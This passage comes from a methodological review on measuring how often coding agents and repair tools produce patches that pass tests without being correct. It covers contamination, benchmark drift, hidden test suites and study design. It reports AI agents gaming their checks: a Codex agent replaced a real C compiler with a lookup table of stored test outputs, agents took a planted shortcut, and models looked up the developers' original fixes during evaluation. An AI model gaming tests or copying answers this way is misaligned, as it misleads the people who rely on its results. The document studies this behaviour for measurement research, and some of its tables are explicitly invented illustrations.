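SWE-bench-Live, SWE-rebench and SorryDB publish success rates without separating unintended solutions from intended ones. To measure an unintended-solution rate, researchers would have to audit the accepted solutions themselves.

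### Uncertain cutoffs and looked-up fixes

Developers don't always publish a model's training cutoff. SWE-rebench uses the release date instead and flags any result that includes tasks created before it. The rule is cautious because training ends before release, but it excludes some usable tasks. It also assumes that the developer doesn't update the model after release.

Fine-tuning can expose a model to material newer than its stated cutoff, and can also help it with tasks it has never seen. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,079 tasks from 2014 to 2025 for training coding agents. Training on them would not expose a model to a 2026 task, but it might give the model practice on the same project with the same kind of tests. It might also teach the model to exploit weak tests, as Tan's model did with weak specifications.

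Tools with internet access can look up the answer, because every repair task that passes step 4 has a known fix, usually a public one. In July 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reported that recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT 5.6, had started to search for the original developers' fixes while working on its test-writing benchmark. The models used a download command, the version-control program git and sometimes the source files of installed packages. Scale Labs changed the dataset to prevent this. Blocking the web would not have been enough, because an installed package can contain the fix.

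Copied fixes, like remembered ones, make a tool's unintended-solution rate look lower, so the comparison favours the newer generation if only that generation looks fixes up. The same update raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500, so the generations also differ in budget.

### Small samples and unrevised tests

A month yields few tasks, and the February 2026 window of the public leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), has 57. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and a published standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. Opus solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so only six gave mixed results, and further runs would add little information. If the 57 tasks are treated as a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error is about 6 points, nine times the published figure.

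Unintended-solution rates are based on even less data, because only accepted patches count. Opus had about 37 accepted patches per run. If seven of those were unintended, the rate would be 19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 34%. Reliably detecting a fall from 20% to 15% between two generations would take about 900 accepted patches from each, or somewhat fewer if both tools solve the same tasks. GitBug-Java's method found about 20 bugs a month, so it would need almost four years to collect 900 bugs, and longer to yield 900 accepted patches because no tool would solve every bug.

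Researchers have also had less time to correct new tests. They have had since 2024 to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, but only weeks for last month's tasks. Yu, Cao and colleagues point out that all variants of SWE-bench, including the live one, take their tests from the developers' pull requests. Developers write such tests to confirm one particular fix, not to catch every wrong alternative.

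Automatic screening helps only partly. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues used language models to remove vague issues. When they compared candidate prompts with human judgements, the one they chose found only 10% of the issues that people had marked as underspecified. (The full pipeline uses three models and drops an issue if any of them objects, so it probably catches more.)

They also labelled the remaining tasks for known problems, such as overly strict tests. With three attempts per task, a Gemini model solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean and 4% of those labelled as having a problem. A month with more problem tasks would therefore look harder, even if the programming were no more difficult.

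### Drift between monthly windows

Renewing a task set removes old tasks that models may remember, but successive generations of tools may then face different tasks. In an invented example, a leaderboard collects 200 new tasks a month, of which 40 have weak tests in January and 80 in June. The old and new tools both get patches accepted for half the tasks of each kind. On well-tested tasks, 5% of either tool's accepted patches are unintended. On weakly tested tasks, the figure is 40% for the old tool and 30% for the new one.

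| | January tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 12 of 100 (12%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |
| New tool | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

The new tool has the lower rate in both months. But if the leaderboard grades each tool only on tasks from the month of its release, it shows 12% for the old tool and 15% for the new one. The change of tasks raised the rate by 7 points, and the new tool's improvement on the June tasks lowered it by 4, which leaves an apparent rise of 3. Neither tool was exposed to any of the tasks beforehand, so contamination did not contribute.

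Success rates on the real leaderboard moved by more than this between January and February 2026. The January figures come from AI-Radar, except for Kimi K2.5, whose figure comes from the leaderboard itself:

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
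| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

All seven models gained between 13 and 21 points in a month. Comparing GLM-5's January result with MiniMax M2.5's February result would show MiniMax ahead by 12.5 points, although GLM-5 led in both months. The order can also change. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 6 points in January but trailed it by 1 in February.

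In February the leaderboard's operators also removed the 80-step limit, stopped showing models a worked demonstration, and added the names of functions that some tests call. The published results can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the new tasks, or from chance, which could shift scores by more than 10 points with so few tasks.

### Frozen windows, overlaps and private sets

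The simplest remedy is to freeze one window that starts after the latest cutoff and run every tool on it. This removes drift and lets researchers correct the tests only once. A longer window also gives a larger sample. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, SWE-rebench has moved from monthly updates to larger batches, the first of which has 110 tasks from March to May 2026.

A frozen window is out of date once a model is released whose training data extends into it. The next comparison needs a new window and new runs of all the older tools, some of which may no longer be available. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard, 63 of the 97 entries have no results for February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was added only three months earlier.

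If nobody can run all the generations together, overlapping windows can connect them. Suppose tools A and B both ran on the January tasks, and B and C both ran on the June tasks. The change from A to C is then estimated as

(B − A on January tasks) + (C − B on June tasks).

The standard error grows with the length of the chain. If each difference has an independent standard error of 5 points, the sum of two differences has a standard error of about 7. The estimate also assumes that a difference measured in one month would hold in another. In the invented example, the new tool's advantage is 2 points on the January tasks and 4 on the June tasks, so the difference would depend on the month even if it were measured perfectly.

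Each new window can also overlap with the previous one by keeping some of its tasks. A change in a tool's results on these shared tasks can't be due to drift in the tasks. But as the shared tasks get older, later models may have trained on them. Rerunning an old tool on every new window is safer, because a model with fixed weights can't learn the new tasks.

Private task sets avoid the problem of age because models can't train on unpublished tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes a private part built from start-ups' code. Its public and held-out parts use projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, which lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't rule it out.

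Private tasks are expensive, so the sets can be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs by eight combinations of model and agent on only ten tasks, or eight runs per task for each combination. A single weak test could produce eight unintended solutions for one combination, or 10% of its runs.

Outsiders also can't check a private set's tests or read its accepted patches, so they have to trust the owner's count of unintended solutions. The set stays private only if the companies hosting the models agree not to keep the tasks they receive during testing. An owner who replaces a private set can publish the old tasks, along with every generation's patches, so that others can audit the results.

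## Study designs that isolate strength

Fresh tasks deal with contamination, but the tools being compared can still differ in their tests, budgets and surrounding software. Researchers can control more of these differences with increasing effort. They can give every tool the same tasks and grade the results with tests withheld from every tool, rerun old tools alongside new ones on the same machine, or vary only the strength of a single tool.

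### One test suite for search, another for grading

In program repair, the two-suite design goes back to Smith and colleagues' experiment on 998 buggy student programs from an introductory C course. For each of the six assignments, the instructor wrote six to nine tests from the description. A second suite of six to ten tests, most of them generated by a tool called KLEE, covered every branch of the instructor's solution.

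Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair), tried to repair the 778 versions that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. Each tool made 20 attempts on every version with each of four samples of those tests, ranging from a quarter of them to the full set, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg produced an accepted patch in 25.9% of its attempts and TrpAutoRepair in 31.1%. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the KLEE tests, which neither tool had access to.

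GenProg and TrpAutoRepair were tested on the same bugs, with the same tests, number of attempts, method of locating faults and rules for choosing replacement code. The main remaining difference was the search, which is genetic in GenProg and random in TrpAutoRepair. It isn't clear which tool was stronger, because TrpAutoRepair succeeded in more attempts but GenProg patched more of the programs (59.9% against 57.1%).

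The choice of hidden suite mattered in this experiment too. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, the patches did much worse on the hidden tests. For example, one of the six programs finds the median of three numbers, and a student's version of it failed one test in each suite. GenProg, guided by the six KLEE tests, half of which contain repeated numbers, found a patch that passed them all. But the patched function gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, and it failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than the student's version had.

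A median of 75% is not an unintended-solution rate, because a patch that fails one hidden test and a patch that fails all of them are both unintended solutions but affect the median very differently. A failed hidden test also doesn't show that a tool exploited the visible tests. The students' final programs failed hidden tests too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between those programs and the tools' patches. The students had seen only how many tests their programs passed, so they could hardly have written special cases for individual tests.

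### Twelve repair tools in one environment

Using two test suites doesn't help if the old tool's results come from its original paper and the new tool's come from a fresh run. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024) reran 12 Java repair tools: three traditional ones, eight based on neural translation, and AlphaRepair, which uses a pretrained language model. The tools worked on 140 Defects4J bugs that developers had fixed by changing one line, and every tool received the exact fault location. Two of the researchers judged every accepted patch.

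The evaluations of RewardRepair, SelfAPR and CURE compared each tool's strength with the published results of TBar, a traditional tool. TBar's original evaluation stopped at the first accepted patch for each bug, while the newer ones continued and could find a correct patch later. When Ouyang and colleagues let every tool continue, TBar correctly fixed 40 bugs, and only AlphaRepair (50) and RewardRepair (45) fixed more. Stopping early also makes an old tool's unintended-solution rate look higher, because a bug whose first accepted patch is wrong counts as an unintended solution even if a later patch would have been correct.

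Their counts allow a comparison of unintended-solution rates across the three groups:

| Tools | Bugs with an accepted patch | No correct patch among them | Accepted patches | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three traditional | 145 | 51 (35%) | 805 | 698 (87%) |
| Eight neural translation | 346 | 134 (39%) | 2,324 | 1,664 (72%) |
| AlphaRepair | 73 | 23 (32%) | 584 | 432 (74%) |

(A bug counts once for each tool that patched it.)

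The rate barely changes from one group to the next when counted by bug, but the traditional tools look clearly worse when it is counted by patch. Across the 12 tools, those that got patches accepted for more bugs tended to have a lower rate per bug (a correlation of about −0.4), but the correlation shrinks to −0.1 without one weak tool that had 17 patched bugs. Across the nine neural systems that Zhong and colleagues tested, the correlation was +0.5, so neither result is good evidence of a trend.

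Some differences between the tools remained in the common environment. The neural tools and AlphaRepair could submit up to 100 candidates per bug, while the traditional tools had a five-hour limit. One traditional tool, PraPR, generated only about 11 patches per bug, compared with AlphaRepair's 96, yet each had no correct patch for 31.5% of the bugs it patched.

Familiarity with the benchmark also remained a confound. On the 76 bugs from projects in the older version of Defects4J, TBar correctly fixed 32 and AlphaRepair 29. On 64 bugs from projects added later, TBar fixed 8 and AlphaRepair 21. A study limited to the older projects would have ranked TBar above AlphaRepair.

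Results on a second benchmark, MuBench, suggest that a single ranking by strength may be too simple. Ouyang and colleagues made 1,700 artificial bugs by changing one operator or value in working code. AlphaRepair restored the original program for 74 of 100 bugs with a wrong comparison operator but only 2 of 100 with a wrong bit-shift operator. PraPR restored 6 and 67, respectively, so which tool is stronger depends on the mix of bugs.

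Ouyang and colleagues had too many accepted patches on MuBench to read, so they counted a patch as correct only if it compiled to the same instructions as the original program. This check never counts an incorrect patch as correct, but it misses correct patches written in a different way. On the Defects4J bugs, where people had also read the patches, it recognised 17 of SimFix's 18 correct patches but only 72 of AlphaRepair's 152. An unintended-solution rate per patch based on this check would make AlphaRepair, the newer tool, look much worse than it is.

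Rerunning old tools can also show that they never worked as their developers intended. Ouyang and colleagues found seven faults in six of the tools, and the developers confirmed and fixed five. Researchers then have to decide whether to use the released or the repaired version to represent the old generation, and running both would show how much the choice matters.

### Changing the strength of a single tool

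Separate tools differ in many ways, even on the same machine. A closer test of the dose-response claim is to give one tool more search steps or a larger model. *SpecBench*, published in May 2026, is the most developed example of this for coding agents.

Zhao and colleagues wrote specifications for 30 programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent builds each program from a skeleton and can run a visible test suite as it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while a hidden suite tests features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may need both in one query. Each task has a reference program that passes both suites, so it is possible to pass all the tests.

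The main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests is different from the unintended-solution rate. A program that passes every visible test and 99% of the hidden ones is an unintended solution, even though its gap is only one point. If a program passes half of each suite, it has no gap, but a checker that requires every visible test to pass would reject it.

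Stronger models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps. More search steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, but code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

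The result for search steps comes closest to isolating strength, because the model and the task stay the same while the search continues. One run shows clearly how more search can do harm. OpenAI's Codex agent was building a C compiler under a search method called AIDE, which keeps several versions and develops the one with the best visible score. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" looks up its input in the table and prints the stored answer. AIDE selected it because it had the higher visible score:

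| C compiler | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler from early in the run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table selected later | 97% | 0% | 97 |

Even here, part of a rising gap is arithmetic, because the gap cannot exceed the visible score. A program that passes 10% of the visible tests can have a gap of at most 10 points, and a search that raises the visible score raises that limit. Plotting the gap against both the visible score and the number of steps would help separate this effect from the effect of additional search.

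An earlier study by the same group, on 43 tasks that involve speeding up code for graphics processors, has a related problem. The share of tasks on which an agent improved the visible measure but not the real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Because this share is counted per task, it rises with the number of visible improvements even if the same fraction of them fails to improve the real measure at every step. The visible measure was the speed of one piece of code, and the real one was the speed of training a whole model, so a genuine speedup of a piece that takes little of the total time could also count as a failure.

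### Does a better model cause a smaller gap?

The MMLU trend supports the view that stronger tools need loopholes less, but it is a correlation across eight models. MMLU is also a coarse measure of strength here because it tests general knowledge, not the ability to build software.

All eight models passed nearly all the visible tests, so they were almost equally strong at finding what the checker accepts. This helped by keeping the weaker models from being judged only on the easy tasks they could solve. But because the visible scores barely varied, the gap between visible and hidden scores depended almost entirely on the hidden score. A smaller gap for better models therefore shows only that they passed more hidden tests, which could be because they exploited the visible tests less or because they wrote better programs.

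The models also ran in different agent software, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.2-Codex ran only in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 only in Claude Code, while the other six models ran in the open-source program OpenCode. Any effect of Codex or Claude Code therefore can't be separated from the effect of its model. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with V4-Pro, or Kimi K2.5 with K2.6, would remove this confound, because each pair consists of successive releases that both ran in OpenCode.

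*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent software affects the rate of unintended solutions. Agents built prediction models for artificial data with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. GPT-5.4 took the shortcut in 50.9% of runs in Codex and 58.0% of matched runs in OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it in 71.1% of runs in Claude Code and 67.0% in OpenCode. Neither change was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that software does not explain the differences between models. That conclusion may be too strong, because the gap between these two models shrank from 20 points to 9 when both ran in OpenCode, and with only about 100 matched runs each, the study could easily miss an effect of several points.

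Using the same software for all models is the cleaner solution. Gabor and colleagues did this with ten models from three developers, all on the same programming problems, and found no significant trend over time. Even with shared software, however, model rankings can differ between benchmarks. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues used the same agent to run three models on two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of empty improvements on the graphics tasks (84%) and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest (70.5%). On ten optimisation problems, Claude's rate was lower than GPT's (33% versus 56%), although chance could have a large effect in such a small sample.

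The effect of code size is also hard to interpret causally. Seven of the nine *SpecBench* tasks below 10,000 lines use Python, while nearly all of those at 25,000 lines or more use C and none use Python. The larger gaps may therefore come partly from the language. Some hidden test suites are also small. One database task has 11 hidden tests, so a single failure adds about nine percentage points to the gap.

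### Incompetence and gaming

Zhao and colleagues report that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. The result is still an unintended solution, but it doesn't show that the agent was gaming its tests.

A useful control is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built earlier under human supervision, and that was not developed against the *SpecBench* tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. This 14.5-point gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. It can't come from tailoring the compiler to the visible tests, so a gap of zero is the wrong baseline. The median gap for agents using AIDE on the same task was 55 points, but the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure gaming, because far more work had gone into the supervised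 compiler.

Zhao and colleagues also added feature combinations to the visible tests. If the agents had the ability and lacked only the right feedback, this should have closed the gap. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Missing feedback and missing ability both seem to contribute to the gap, in proportions that vary by task.

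Other studies have found the same ambiguity in hidden tests. Across the three commercial agents that Gabor and colleagues tested on sound problems, nine solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts, and each of those failed just one hidden test. Meanwhile, three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test with a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem in general. In *BAITBENCH*, about 70% of the runs that judges considered honest still did slightly worse on the hidden data. The size of the drop was more informative. On the prediction tasks scored by error, the median increase in error was 0.012 for honest runs and 1.005 for the others. (The judges could see the hidden scores, so this is partly circular.)

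Honest errors should become less common as tools improve, but exploits may not. The total can therefore fall even while exploits rise, if honest errors drop by more than exploits increase.

### A preregistered change of one component

A correlation between strength and the unintended-solution rate is consistent with all these explanations. An experiment can rule out most of them by changing one component and fixing everything else in advance. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used this design, changing only the checker.

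Zhang trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, to write short Python programs, rewarding it when its program passed the tests. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests of the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. In the other arm, it came from a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, random seeds, settings and 400 training steps. Zhang trained five models in each arm and graded them all on 292 other tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

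Before the experiment, Zhang chose as the main question whether training on the weak tests would lower scores on the other tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. The models trained on stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74, so any loss was below the 1.5-point margin. The weak tests nevertheless inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, so the reward showed an improvement that the hidden tests did not confirm.

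Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests and failed the stronger ones. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The figure had been 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more defects in the stronger suite. Treating every failure on the stronger tests as an unintended solution would have roughly doubled the count.

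The experiment also tracked the models as they improved during training. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, so training does not seem to have taught them to look for gaps in the tests. Two other model families showed no rise either, including in new runs of 800 steps, though a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected. These are very small models on very short tasks, and larger models may behave differently.

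The study is a good model because Zhang planned the comparison before collecting the data, labelled each later analysis as exploratory, and reported two failed checks of the procedure for recognising wrong programs. Zhang would conclude "no effect" only if the whole interval lay within the margin, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large.

The same approach could test strength directly. Researchers would keep the checker and agent software fixed and assign tasks either to a small or large model from one family, or to a short or long search. The tasks would also have to be newer than both models' training data.

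### A protocol for three generations

Suppose researchers want to compare a traditional repair tool, a neural translation system and a current coding agent. They could proceed as follows:

1. Register the plan. It states the main comparison, the denominator, the rule for unintended solutions and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Freeze a set of tasks newer than every tool's training data. Each task has one test suite for the search and another for grading.
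3. Run all three tools on the same machines, with matched budgets and the same information about the fault. Save every candidate in order, so that the results at smaller budgets are available too.
4. Apply one acceptance rule. A candidate counts as accepted if it passes all the search tests, in the same software environment for every tool.
5. Mix the accepted patches and have reviewers label them without knowing which tool wrote them. The reviewers use the grading tests as evidence, not as the verdict. For each unintended solution, they also record whether it looks like an honest error or an exploit.
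6. Standardise the rates to one mix of task difficulty, and report the raw rates next to them.
7. Calculate the intervals by resampling tasks.

The number of accepted solutions needed depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. To distinguish true rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each tool needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

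Detecting a difference between unintended-solution rates of 20% and 30% takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 accepted solutions per tool, if the solutions are independent. Testing all three pairs of tools, with a correction for multiple comparisons, raises the number to about 390. Showing that a newer tool's rate is less than 5 percentage points higher than an older tool's takes about 930 per tool if both true rates are 25%.

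The weakest tool determines how many tasks the study needs. If the traditional tool gets a patch accepted on 20% of tasks, the study needs 1,450 tasks to collect 290 accepted patches. A 500-task benchmark would be enough only for tools that get patches accepted on at least 58% of tasks.

Running each tool several times per task looks like a cheap way to get more patches, but repeated patches for one task tend to share the same errors. With m accepted patches per task and a correlation of ρ between their labels, the required number of patches grows by a factor of

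1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five patches per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the study needs 870 patches per tool, from 174 tasks instead of 290. That triples the number of patches to judge. Even with unlimited patches per task, the study would need at least 145 tasks.

In Zhang's audit, the 95% interval around 47.57% would have been about 46% to 49% if the 2,821 programs had been independent. Resampling whole tasks widened it to 36% to 61%. By that measure, the programs carried about as much information as 66 independent ones.

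To calculate such an interval, researchers draw tasks at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original set. They keep all the tools' patches for each drawn task together, recalculate the standardised rates and the differences between tools, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Keeping the patches together accounts for the fact that a weak test suite can accept unintended solutions from all the tools on the same task. If most tasks come from a few projects, resampling whole projects is safer.

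The labelling can be cheaper than the number of tasks suggests. In this example, the reviewers label all 290 of the traditional tool's accepted patches, then draw 290 from each newer tool with the same mix of difficulty. The rates in these samples are already standardised. A separate sample from tasks that only the newer tools solved covers the cases that the traditional tool never reached. The main samples might give these invented results, with one patch per task and tasks treated as independent:

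| Tool | Unintended solutions | Rate (95% interval) | Honest errors | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 87 of 290 | 30% (25–35%) | 85 | 2 |
| Neural translation | 72 of 290 | 25% (20–30%) | 66 | 6 |
| Coding agent | 58 of 290 | 20% (15–25%) | 44 | 14 |

The rate fell 10 points from the first tool to the last, with an interval of about 3 to 17, and about 5 points at each step, with an interval of roughly −2 to 12. The data therefore support a lower rate for the coding agent than for the traditional tool, but not a steady fall across the three generations. Exploits rose from 2 to 14 while the total fell, so a team worried about exploits would draw a different conclusion than a team that counts all wrong patches alike.

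The table also can't show that strength caused the fall, because the three tools differ in method and training. The researchers could run the coding agent with a smaller model from the same family, at the same budget and on the same tasks. If the agent's unintended-solution rate were then close to 30%, model strength would be a plausible cause. If the rate stayed near 20% while the agent solved far fewer tasks, they would have to look for the cause in the agent's software or in what the two models' training had in common.
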